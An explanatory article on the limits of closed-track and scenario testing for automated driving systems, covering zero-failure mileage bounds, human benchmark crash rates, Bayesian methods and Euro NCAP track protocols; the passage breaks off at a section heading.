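# Why passing track and weather tests does not prove a self-driving system safe, and what other evaluation methods add

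## What is tested before deployment, and what a claim of safety says

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task, at least in some conditions, without a human supervising. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Waymo had opened its robotaxi service to the public in ten US cities by early 2026. Developers test such cars before carrying the public in them, often in conditions the developers choose. Even if a car completes every run on a closed track, by day and night and on dry and wet asphalt, nobody can say from those runs how often it will crash in a city. The runs show what the car did in the situations its testers staged, but its crash rate in a city also depends on how often each kind of situation occurs there, including kinds that nobody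 thought to stage.

Most ADSs divide driving into stages. Cameras, radar and often lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) feed sensing software that locates lanes, vehicles, pedestrians and signals. Prediction software estimates where each road user will be over the next few seconds. Planning software picks a path and a speed, and control software turns these into steering and braking commands. This cycle repeats many times a second, and an error at one stage carries into the next. For example, if the sensing software places a neighboring car half a meter too far left, the prediction software may miss the start of a lane change, and the car brakes late. Some newer designs replace the stages with a single neural network trained on examples to do the whole job. Engineers cannot easily interpret such networks, and Liu and colleagues warn that the networks' failures are hard to predict,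 in routine driving as well as in rare cases.

Driver assistance can look like self-driving to a passenger, but a human must supervise it and remains responsible. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) classifies systems that control both steering and speed under a driver's continuous oversight as Level 2 on the automation scale published by SAE, an engineering society. The driver catches some of the system's mistakes, so the crash record reflects the driver and the system together. Manufacturers have shown that driver assistance is safe by driving many test kilometers on test grounds and public roads. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) judged that approach too expensive for higher levels of automation, which require very large test distances.

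Developers test self-driving systems in several settings. On a closed track, staff stage encounters between a real car and dummies, soft targets or other vehicles under their control. In simulation, the driving software runs in computer-generated traffic, and a tester can repeat a near-collision thousands of times with small changes without hurting anyone. In supervised road testing, the only one of these settings with unscripted traffic, the system drives on public streets while a safety driver sits ready to take over. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) ranks the settings by how much the tester controls, which is least on public roads, more on a closed track and most in simulation.

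### The operational design domain and its scenarios

No ADS on the market drives everywhere. Each has an operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, speeds, times of day and weather in which its developer designed it to operate. One robotaxi's ODD might include the surface streets of part of a city, at up to 45 mph, at any hour, in any weather except snow. An ODD defines which conditions are included but not how often they occur, so it can include heavy rain at night whether that makes up 5% of the driving or 0.1%.

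It also assumes the nominal conditions that Li and colleagues describe, in which road markings are clear, there are no temporary construction sites, other road users obey the traffic rules, and the vehicle has no flat tire or brake failure. Some of these assumptions fail on real streets every day, so tests that stay within them omit some of the conditions the car will meet.

Inside the ODD, testers describe traffic as scenarios. A scene is a snapshot of the road, the road users and the relations among them, and a scenario is a sequence of scenes over time. Menzel and colleagues proposed describing scenarios at three levels of detail: functional, logical and concrete. A fourth level, abstract, sits between functional and logical. It was first defined in 2021, according to *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025). A cut-in with made-up numbers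 can illustrate all four levels.

The functional scenario is a sentence for human readers: on a dry two-lane motorway, a slower car moves from the next lane into the ADS vehicle's lane, a short distance ahead. Experts use such sentences early in development, when they are listing hazards.

The abstract scenario puts the same content into a form that a computer can check. For a cut-in, the constraints are that car A is first in the lane beside the ADS vehicle and later ahead of it in the same lane, that A is slower throughout, and that the gap is below some threshold when A crosses the line. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) expresses such constraints in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true and in what order. Any stretch of driving that meets the constraints counts as a cut-in, regardless of the cars' exact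 movements.

The logical scenario gives each parameter a range. The ADS vehicle travels at 25 to 35 meters per second, A is up to 10 meters per second slower, the gap at the crossing is 5 to 50 meters, and the lane change takes 2 to 6 seconds. The definition by Menzel and colleagues allows a probability distribution over these ranges but does not require one.

The concrete scenario fixes every value. The ADS vehicle is traveling at 30 meters per second (about 67 mph) and A at 25, the gap is 20 meters, and the lane change takes 3 seconds. If neither car changes speed, they collide four seconds after A crosses the line.

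Testers can run only concrete scenarios, and one logical scenario contains a great many of them. The count depends on the number of variables, the width of their ranges and the size of the steps (*SceML*, 2021). Ten values for each of the four cut-in parameters give 10,000 concrete scenarios. Adding ten levels of road grip and ten of daylight raises the total to a million for cut-ins alone.

Neurohr and colleagues point out that the original definition of a "concrete" scenario leaves open whether the term means a set of starting conditions or the full sequence of scenes that followed. The difference matters on a track because the ADS determines its own response, so two systems with the same starting conditions will produce different sequences. A single system may also produce different sequences from one run to the next, since the deep learning models in modern vehicles, as Liu and colleagues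 note, do not always behave the same way twice.

### How often each scenario occurs

The operational distribution supplies what the ODD lacks: how often each scenario occurs in the traffic the vehicle will drive in. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, use it to define a probability of failure per scenario, or pfs:

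pfs = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx

Here x is a concrete scenario, and the integral runs over all concrete scenarios in the ODD. I(x) is 1 if the system fails in x and 0 otherwise. A failure can be a crash, a near miss or any other event the assessor cares about. Op(x) is the weight of x in the operational distribution. The integral gives the share of traffic, by frequency, in which the system fails.

Suppose that close cut-ins make up one in 1,000 scenarios on a city's roads, and that the system crashes in 1% of them and in no other scenario. Its probability of failure is then 1 in 100,000 per scenario. In a city where close cut-ins are ten times as common, the same car and software would have a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, even though the track results have not changed.

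Driving on the roads of the ODD samples the operational distribution without anyone having to specify it. Zhao and colleagues treat accumulated miles as a random sequence of concrete scenarios, which occur as often as they do in traffic. A track program works through a list that people wrote. This is a sensible way to find defects, but it doesn't measure the residual risk, which is the crash risk that remains after testing and repair. Zhao and colleagues argue that this risk is unknown even when a team has covered its whole list and fixed every failure, because coverage measures which parts of the scenario space the tests have exercised and cannot be converted into a probability of crashing.

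The number of faults fixed does not show that a system is safe either. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of normal operation. An engineer could fix a hundred such faults and barely change the failure rate. Scenario tests can still help estimate residual risk if someone estimates how often each scenario occurs, but the risk estimate is only as good as those frequencies.

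### Capability claims and rate claims

"The car can avoid a collision when another car cuts in 20 meters ahead" is a capability claim, and each clean test run adds support for it. "The car crashes less than once per million miles in Phoenix" is a rate claim. Clean runs on a track do not support it, however many there are, unless the mix of situations tested resembles Phoenix traffic or someone reweights the results to match.

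Liu and colleagues based their proposal for third-party testing on this difference. Their Behavioral Competency Test works like a driver's license exam. It puts the ADS through set scenarios, such as car-following and cut-ins, at several levels of risk, and records whether each run ends in a crash. Their Driving Intelligence Test places the ADS in simulated traffic that reproduces natural driving and estimates how often it crashes. One reason for having both is that a staged test begins with the car already in a risky situation, so it does not measure how the car's own driving partly determines which situations it meets. For example, a car that lingers in other drivers' blind spots will meet more cut-ins than a car that does not, even if the two handle a staged cut-in equally well.

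Capability claims are also narrower than they look. A car that copes with a 10-meter cut-in may not cope with a 30-meter one, even though the 30-meter one is easier. Li and colleagues use "rationality" to mean that a pass on a harder test implies a pass on easier ones. They tested eight open autopilots for rationality and a related kind of consistency, and most fell short. Some passes also provide no evidence of careful driving. In one of their examples, the car reaches a green light at a distance and speed that let it through without changing its behavior, so a reckless system would pass just as a careful one would.

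Harsh conditions do not necessarily account for most crashes. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of autonomous vehicle crashes happened with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behavior beforehand. Most driving also happens in ordinary conditions, so ice and fog could still make each mile more dangerous. But a test program that concentrated on them would neglect the conditions in which most of these crashes happened.

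A checkable claim about a rate has to name an event (a crash, an injury or a death), the rate of that event, the domain in which the rate holds, the comparison that makes it good or bad, and a confidence level, which expresses how strongly the data rule out a worse rate. Published claims often omit some of these. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites the finding that Waymo vehicles in driverless operation had a police-reportable crash involvement rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years. This finding specifies the event, the domain and the comparison, but as cited it has no absolute rate or confidence level and does not cover deaths. A safety case, the structured argument for releasing a system, would need to fill each of these gaps.

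### Human benchmark rates

The usual comparison is with human drivers. The main American figures come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency.

| Event in the United States | Period | Rate | Roughly one per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 2024 | 1.19 per 100 million miles | 84 million miles |
| Death | 2025, projected | 1.10 per 100 million miles | 91 million miles |
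| Death | First half of 2026, early estimate | 1.02 per 100 million miles | 98 million miles |
| Injured person | 2024 | 74 per 100 million miles | 1.4 million miles |
| Police-reported crash | 2024 | 1.9 per million miles | 530,000 miles |
| Vehicle in a police-reported crash | 2024 | 3.3 per million miles | 300,000 miles |

NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) gives the death and injury rates for 2024. Its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) gives the 2025 projection, and a November 2026 press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, gives the latest figure. The last two rows are 6.18 million crashes and the 10.9 million vehicles in them, each divided by 3,294 billion miles of driving. They differ because a collision between two cars is one crash but involves two vehicles,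 both of which contribute miles to the total. If a robotaxi fleet's crash rate counts every crash the fleet is involved in and divides by the fleet's own miles, it should be compared with 3.3 per million miles, not 1.9.

A national average is a poor benchmark for a local service because death rates differ between states. In the first quarter of 2026, by NHTSA's early estimates, Minnesota had 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles and Mississippi had 1.60. The average also changes over time. It was 1.38 in 2021, so a system that matched the drivers of 2021 would be about a quarter worse than those of 2025. The average also includes drunk drivers, and alcohol-impaired driving accounted for 30% of the deaths in 2024, so an ADS could do better than the average human driver and still do worse than a sober one.

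Crash counts have a different weakness, because many crashes are never reported to the police. Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023) estimate in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* that police reports miss about 60% of crashes that damage only property and 32% of crashes that injure someone, mostly with minor or moderate injuries. A telephone survey for NHTSA, completed in 2010, gave a lower figure of about 30% of all crashes. The National Safety Council (NSC), an American nonprofit, estimates that there were 13.1 million crashes in 2024, including unreported ones, which is more than twice the police count. The human crash rate for 2024 is about 2.7 per million miles using the survey's share, or about 4.0 using the council's total.

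ADS operators must report crashes to NHTSA that fall far below the threshold for a police report, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* explains. Waymo went further in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), including contacts between vehicles at under 2 mph and a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car. Comparing such a list with police-reported crashes by human drivers makes the ADS look worse than it is.

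This problem largely doesn't affect death counts, because NHTSA takes a census of fatal crashes, but deaths are rare. The Waymo data covered 6.1 million miles, and the 2024 national rate implies about 0.07 deaths over that distance. A very safe system, an average human driver, and a system several times worse than that driver would each probably record no deaths over so few miles.

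## How many miles or test runs it takes to bound a crash rate

A record with no deaths puts an upper bound on the death rate, but it does not show that the rate is zero. The bound falls as more miles are driven without a death. The same short calculation gives the bound for road miles and for track runs.

### The 3/n limit

Suppose a car has the same probability p of failing in every trial, and no trial affects another. A trial can be a mile of driving or a staged encounter, and a failure can be a death, a crash or whatever else the tester is counting. The probability of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. For a car that fails often, a long clean record would be an extraordinary piece of luck, so a tester who has seen one can rule out high values of p. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which the record would have had only a 5% chance of staying clean:

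(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and so

p = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

A hundred clean trials put the limit at about 3%, and a thousand put it at 0.3%.

This figure is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A perfect car would pass a thousand trials without a failure, but a car that fails on average once in 2,000 trials would also pass about 61% of the time. The 95% means that a car exactly at the limit would pass the test 5% of the time, and a worse car less often. It does not mean that this particular car has a 95% chance of being better than the limit.

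### Kalra and Paddock's mileage figures

From 2009 to 2015, Google's self-driving cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had 11 crashes, none of them fatal. Developers were presenting this kind of data to Congress. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, calculated how many test miles would be enough to demonstrate that self-driving cars are safe. The argument over test mileage starts from this report, but software engineers already knew the general problem. Littlewood and Strigini had written in 1993 about failure rates too low for testing alone to demonstrate.

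Their benchmark was the 2013 American traffic death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n = 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The requirement grows as human drivers get safer. At the rate for the first half of 2026, 1.02 per 100 million miles, it is 294 million miles. It also depends on the confidence level, rising to 422 million miles at 99% and falling to 64 million at 50%, a level Kalra and Paddock say the car industry sometimes uses for components.

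The 275 million miles are a minimum because the calculation allows no deaths, and a good system can easily have one over that distance. A system with a death rate 20% below the human rate would have only about a 9% chance of driving that far without a death, and a system with one-fifth the human rate would have about a 55% chance.

A tester who decides beforehand to tolerate one death needs 435 million miles. But Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues point out in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) that extending a test after it has failed gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck. If a developer plans for 275 million miles without a death, has one, and then extends the test to 435 million, a system exactly at the human death rate passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

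Kalra and Paddock next calculated how far a fleet must drive to measure its death rate rather than just bound it. When a fleet has x deaths, chance moves the count up or down by about √x, so the 95% margin of error is 1.96/√x of the count. A 20% margin therefore requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths. At the human rate, a fleet would be expected to drive 8.8 billion miles before reaching 96 deaths, which would take the same 100 cars 400 years.

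Showing an improvement over human drivers can take even more driving. Suppose a fleet's true death rate is 20% below the human one. Over 5 billion miles it would have about 43 deaths, where human drivers would have 54. A count of 43 is just low enough to be statistically significant, but chance is as likely to push the count above 43 as below it, so the test would fail to show the improvement half the time. To succeed 80% of the time, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the improvement were only 5%. The report gives both the 5 billion and 11 billion figures for a 20% improvement, so accounts that quote different ones can seem to contradict each other.

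| Goal of the test drive (Kalra and Paddock) | Deaths, 1.09 per 100 million miles | Reported injuries, 77 per 100 million miles | Reported crashes, 190 per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if nothing goes wrong (95% confidence) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% (95% confidence) | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
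| Rate 20% better than the human one (95% confidence, 80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileages in the columns for injuries and crashes are far easier to reach than those in the column for deaths. A large fleet can cover 65 million miles, and a system that is much better than human drivers needs fewer. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), but only years after it began selling rides. Kalra and Paddock asked what a developer could show before release, and concluded that test driving could not settle the question for deaths. They called for other kinds of testing, for pilot programs, and for regulations that adapt as evidence comes in.

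### Three hundred clean runs on a track

On a track, the limit depends on the number of runs rather than miles. Suppose a car completes 300 runs of one hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, and never hits the dummy. The 95% upper limit on its chance of failing is 3/300, or 1% per run. If that hazard occurs once per 10,000 miles in the city (a made-up figure), a 1% chance of failing means one crash per million miles. Human-driven vehicles are in about 3.3 police-reported crashes per million miles from all causes. So even after 300 perfect runs, this one hazard could still cause crashes at nearly a third of the total human rate. Lowering the limit for this hazard to one crash per 100 million miles would take 30,000 clean runs.

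Now suppose the testers stage ten such hazards, all equally common, with 300 clean runs of each. The limit for the ten together is still one crash per million miles, not ten, because a car that failed 1% of the time on every hazard would almost certainly have failed somewhere in the 3,000 runs. But the runs set no limit on crashes from an eleventh hazard that nobody staged. In the talk *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018), a specialist in self-driving safety, objects that closed courses and simulation both test only what somebody has thought of.

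### What the limit takes for granted

The calculation assumes that trials are independent, but 300 runs of one encounter on one afternoon are not. The light, the asphalt, the dummy and the software are the same each time, so a car that avoids the dummy once will probably avoid it again. If the 300 runs give only as much information as 30 independent ones, the upper limit on the crash rate is 10%, not 1%. Road miles also aren't independent when a fleet drives the same streets through the same sunny month.

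Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied this problem using the protection software of a nuclear power plant. They found that assuming tests are independent can make reliability claims extremely optimistic, since software with an unacceptable failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long test without failing. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that the assumption sometimes makes almost no difference and sometimes makes too much to ignore. In some of its cases, a record without failures gives less confidence than a record with failures, presumably because a tester would also get a perfect score by repeating one easy test.

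The calculation also assumed a constant failure rate. ISO 21448, the international standard for hazards that arise when a car's systems work as designed but misjudge a situation, gives an example that uses the same formula. Betschinske and colleagues set out the underlying model, in which events are independent and occur at a constant rate per mile. Snow, a new city or a change in traffic can change that rate. If a fleet drives 275 million miles in Phoenix without a failure, the result bounds the failure rate only for Phoenix, in the seasons and at the hours when the fleet drove.

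Software changes are a harder problem because developers make them all the time. Suppose the 100 cars in Kalra and Paddock's example get new software every month. Each version then covers about 1.8 million miles. If no one dies in those miles, the upper limit on that version's death rate is about 164 per 100 million miles, which is 150 times the human rate. To count miles from earlier versions too, the developer has to argue that the new version is no worse. Retraining makes this difficult because it adjusts the neural network as a whole, so a fix for school buses may change how the car responds to cyclists. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes to a system's design can shift its behavior significantly.

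Miles driven with earlier software versions may still count as evidence if the car has a simple safety monitor, built without machine learning and verified separately. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that such a monitor might catch most dangerous errors, so the failure rate of the whole car could stay roughly steady while the learned software changed. This works only if the monitor catches the errors of each new version. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) addresses a related question, whether evidence that a simulator matches reality still holds after a retraining or a new sensor. It recommends working out which claims a change affects and measuring those again, instead of keeping or discarding all the evidence.

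The last assumption is that the trials are a representative sample of the driving the system will do. Road miles meet this assumption only if the routes and hours match those of the planned service, and track runs do not meet it at all. Converting the 1% in the pedestrian example to a crash rate required a made-up figure for how often the hazard occurs, once per 10,000 miles. Even with a real figure, the 300 runs would need to vary as the hazard does in traffic, with children as well as adults and at different speeds and distances.

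One flaw of supervised road driving is that the failure count depends partly on the operators' reactions and partly on the analysts' judgment. Kalra and Paddock note that test cars almost always carried trained operators, who took over when a failure seemed imminent. Analysts then had to judge whether the car would have crashed if the operator had not intervened.

### The heavy tail

Developers count the failures they find during test driving and also fix them. Whether a billion miles of driving and fixing leaves very little wrong depends on how many different kinds of hazard remain. Koopman shows this with two imaginary cars, each of which meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles.

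The first car still has 100 kinds of unexpected problem, each occurring on average once per 100 million miles. After a billion miles of testing, each has occurred about ten times, and the engineers may have fixed them all.

The second car has 100,000 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. A billion miles of testing produces about 1,000 surprises, as it did for the first car, but nearly all are of different kinds. Fixing all 1,000 removes about 1% of the problem, so the average distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

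Before any repairs, the two cars fail at the same rate, so no number of test miles can distinguish them. They differ in whether the surprises repeat. Koopman calls the second situation a heavy tail, in which a great many hazards, each too rare to plan for, together make up a large share of the risk. The 2018 blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* argues that a heavy tail could defeat any simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing. But the numbers in the example are invented, and Koopman's slide puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". The example shows what would happen if real traffic were like this, but it doesn't establish how heavy the tail is.

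In a more recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman argues that the tail is heavy enough to be a permanent problem, partly because ordinary things combine in so many ways. Any good training set will include pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on a stop sign's fixed pole, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign. Koopman also doubts that retraining always fixes a known fault, and cites a March 2026 *Wired* article about a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

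Koopman's standard is whether a developer can catch enough cases to make the remaining risk acceptable, even if the car has not encountered all of them. Koopman thinks this is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all. Meanwhile, companies have remote staff who advise a car when its software is uncertain. This helps only if the software detects its uncertainty, and machine learning tends to be overconfident in situations unlike its training data.

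### The curse of rarity

Rarity makes a self-driving car harder to train as well as to test. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) use the phrase to mean that dangerous events are so uncommon that most driving data contain almost no information about them. They distinguish this from the better-known curse of dimensionality, in which the number of possible situations grows very quickly with the number of variables, as it does for cut-ins. A problem can have one curse without the other, as with a lottery, which has few variables but a very rare prize.

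Liu and Feng's argument concerns how neural networks learn. Each training step averages over a batch of examples to calculate how to adjust the network. Suppose only one example in a million involves danger, and the rest contribute nothing on average to what the network learns about safety. The rest still add random noise, which obscures what the network could learn from the dangerous examples. Liu and Feng prove that, under a simplifying assumption about that noise, the variance of the average is at least a million times what it would be if the calculation used only the dangerous examples and counted the others as zero.

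Training only on dangerous examples could help with the rarity of dangerous events, but someone must first decide which examples to include. The network has to learn from near misses in which the car did the right thing, as well as from crashes. It is also hard to handle rare events and many variables together. Importance sampling, which makes rare events more frequent in a test and then corrects the results for this, can become unreliable when a situation has many variables. Deep learning handles many variables well but rare events badly.

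*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the probability of a crash in any one time step at between one in a billion and one in a million, and notes that crashes this rare make estimates noisy even with enormous datasets. At those rates, a dataset of a billion time steps would contain between one and a thousand crashes on average.

### Giving credit for earlier evidence

The 3/n limit doesn't account for anything a developer did before the test, so a car with a carefully verified backup system needs the same 275 million miles as a car without one. Bayesian inference can include this earlier evidence in a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates. Each mile without a failure then shifts probability from the higher rates to the lower ones.

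Nobody can honestly specify the whole prior distribution, and when the data contain no failures, the answer depends heavily on its shape. Even priors meant to express ignorance give different results. A flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, reproduces the 275 million miles. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight near zero and lowers the figure to about 176 million without any new evidence about the car.

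Zhao, Salako and colleagues ask the assessor for much less. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, can start from a single statement such as "we are 90% confident that the death rate meets our engineering goal". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that is least favorable to the car. For a clean record, this prior has only two points. It puts 90% of the weight exactly on the goal, which is the worst rate that still meets it. It puts the other 10% just above the rate that the developer wants to claim, where a bad car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. Bayes' theorem then gives the number of clean miles:

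n = ln[ c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ) ] / (p − ε)

ε is the engineering goal, θ is the prior confidence that the car meets it, p is the claimed rate, and c is the required confidence in that claim. In the paper's example, the goal is a car 100 times as safe as the human drivers of 2013, but the claim is only that the car is at least as safe as they were, with 95% confidence. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who is 10% confident needs 476 million. At 50% confidence, the formula gives 273 million, almost the same as the calculation with no prior.

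If the assessor starts out 95% confident, n is zero and the car needs no road test, because the assessor already has the confidence the test was meant to establish. Much of the reduction in miles therefore comes from the prior. To support the 69 million miles figure, someone has to show, before the car has driven on public roads, that 90% confidence in its being 100 times as safe as human drivers is justified.

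Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest basing that figure on what proportion of similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be free of dangerous faults. This is reasonable for a simple backup system that stops the car, but driving software built on neural networks has only a short track record. Betschinske and colleagues object that there is no standard way to turn expert knowledge or data from an earlier system into a prior. Until there is one, they recommend the flat prior, which gives up the reduction in required testing.

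Conservative Bayesian inference can also require far more miles than the standard calculation when deaths occur. To claim a death rate 20% below the human one after 43 deaths, a developer would need 5 billion miles under the standard calculation, but 79 billion under conservative Bayesian inference, starting from 90% confidence that the car meets that goal. The least favorable prior in this case puts the 90% on a death rate so close to zero that 43 deaths all but rule it out, and many more miles are then needed to rebuild confidence.

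The same paper calculates how many clean miles a system needs after a software update. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million clean miles, and the developer believes that the new version is no worse. If the developer is certain of this, the new version needs no miles of its own. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million, well over twice what the old version needed. The figures are the same for a move to a new city. Past a certain point, more clean miles on the old version weaken the case for the new one, because they make it likelier that the old version was exceptionally safe and so leave more room for the new version to be worse.

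*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies this reasoning to a car whose software stays the same while the season changes. In its example, difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand clean winter scenarios then replace only about 120 clean summer ones, even though the car is moving from harder conditions to easier ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether winter evidence applies to summer. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

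### Ways to validate with less driving

Developers are not expected to drive billions of miles before release. A draft standard, ISO/TS 5083, suggests that a similar amount of road testing to today's driver assistance seems appropriate for cars that drive themselves but can ask a human to take over. Betschinske and colleagues note that the usual calculation gives distances too long to drive for higher levels of automation, and they reviewed ten ways to address this. The simplest is to lower the confidence level. The example in ISO 21448 uses 67%, which would cut the 275 million miles to about 100 million, but a car whose crash rate is no better than the limit would then have a one-in-three chance of passing.

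Counting something that happens more often than crashes is more promising. Automatic emergency braking sometimes brakes a car hard for no reason, and occasionally the car behind runs into it. If one false braking in 100 leads to a collision (an illustrative figure), the acceptable rate of false braking is 100 times the acceptable rate of collisions, and a tester can check it in a hundredth of the distance. But the tester has to know this ratio, and for a self-driving car it may also differ from one system to the next, because the car's own driving affects which situations it gets into.

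Disengagements, when a safety driver takes over, are another frequent event. According to Liu and Feng, California's 2021 reports show about one per 50,000 miles. Zhao, Salako and colleagues argue that the trend in disengagements is useful for planning a test program, but that nobody should extrapolate it to support a safety claim.

Redundant sensors can reduce the test driving needed even further if they fail independently. Suppose the cameras and the lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters, and a tester can check each sensor separately against the much easier target of one in 1,000. But if a tenth of the misses have a shared cause, such as heavy fog, both sensors will miss one pedestrian in 10,000, which is 100 times worse. So the developer also has to show that the sensors do not fail together,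 which testing each one separately does not do.

Near misses can also help estimate a crash rate. Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics for estimating events more extreme than any in the data, such as a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river levels. For driving, the analyst measures how close each encounter came to a collision, for example by the seconds left before impact, then fits a curve to the closest encounters and extends it to zero, where a collision occurs. Betschinske and colleagues report that Åsljung and co-workers applied this method to ordinary human driving, got collision rates consistent with traffic statistics, and needed far less distance than a zero-failure test. Others have since applied it to data from self-driving cars' sensors. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes work by Anis and colleagues that estimated crash risk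 this way on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

However, the answer depends heavily on which measure of closeness the analyst picks, and the method assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. That is plausible for a driver who follows too closely, since many short gaps will precede a collision. It is less plausible for a car that fails to detect one unusual kind of pedestrian, because that car might keep comfortable distances right up to the crash.

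Some of the methods apply directly to software updates. Developers already record what the sensors detect on the road and replay the recordings through new software, which can spare them a new road test for every version. Betschinske and colleagues accept replay in place of a new road test if the developer has validated the replay and changed only the software. If the developer replaces or moves a sensor, the old recordings no longer show what the system would detect. In sequential testing, the tester checks the evidence continuously and stops once it is strong enough. This removes the need to start again after every failure, but it rarely shortens the minimum distance. To require less distance than the zero-failure test at 99% confidence, the tester would have to accept at least a 92% chance of rejecting a system that meets the stricter target.

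The most widely discussed option is to replace miles with selected scenarios, but Betschinske and colleagues consider its effect on total test effort uncertain and unproven. They found no established way to convert a set of scenarios into an equivalent number of miles, and no agreement on how much coverage is enough. They conclude that all ten methods have substantial gaps and that none can fully replace driving on real roads.

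## Experiments on closed test tracks

On a closed track, testers can stage a hazard for a real car, and nobody gets hurt if the car fails to stop. How well the result applies to public roads depends mostly on how closely the staged hazard resembles the real one and how often the testers repeat the test.

### How testers stage a hazard

Euro NCAP, a European program that gives new cars safety ratings of up to five stars, details one version of the method in its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026). The protocol uses articulated dummies for pedestrians and mostly soft targets, which a test car can hit without damage, for other road users. *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four-pronged shake-up*, a test-track report in the British magazine Auto Express, describes foam bodies containing metal plates or shavings that make them reflect radar and lidar as a real vehicle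 would. Each target rides on a computer-controlled platform a few centimeters high, which passes under the car's wheels in a collision.

The protocol also requires the testers' equipment to measure position to within 3 centimeters and speed to within 0.1 km/h, at least 100 times a second. A run counts only if the car and the target stay within set limits until the car's safety system reacts. A pedestrian dummy's speed may be off by no more than 0.2 km/h, and on a straight approach the car may deviate no more than 5 centimeters from its planned path.

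Testers keep an ordinary car on a prescribed path by fitting robots that steer it and work its pedals. They can't do this with an automated driving system (ADS), because choosing the path and speed is part of what the system is being tested on. Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues, in *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper from Waymo, point out that a prescribed path would only test how well the system follows directions. They changed what happened around the car instead.

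A trigger also has to start the dummy moving at the right moment. It can be based on the car's distance from the dummy or the time since the car set off. If the trigger comes half a second late, a dummy walking at 1 meter per second will be half a meter from where it should be, and a near miss may become an easy pass.

The simplest pass criterion is that the car never touches the target. Euro NCAP also gives partial credit in some tests. When a car approaches the back of a stationary motorcycle at 60 km/h, avoiding it scores green, hitting it at up to 10 km/h scores yellow, and hitting it at more than 30 km/h scores red. When the car turns across another vehicle's path, any impact scores red. Researchers often also record the smallest gap between the car and the target, since missing by 5 meters is better than missing by 10 centimeters.

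Track tests are worth the trouble because they use a real car, with the sensors, computer, brakes and tires that it will use in traffic. A simulator only approximates these. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared a small robot car with a simulated copy of it. Under the same throttle commands, the simulated car traveled 30% farther than the real one, and the radius of its left turns was 45% too small.

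Track tests and road tests both use the real car, but a track lets testers stage and repeat events that would be too dangerous to stage on a public street, such as a child running out from behind a parked van. Track tests are slow and expensive, however, and Betschinske and colleagues add that testers cannot reproduce the outdoor conditions from one run to the next.

### The GoMentum experiment

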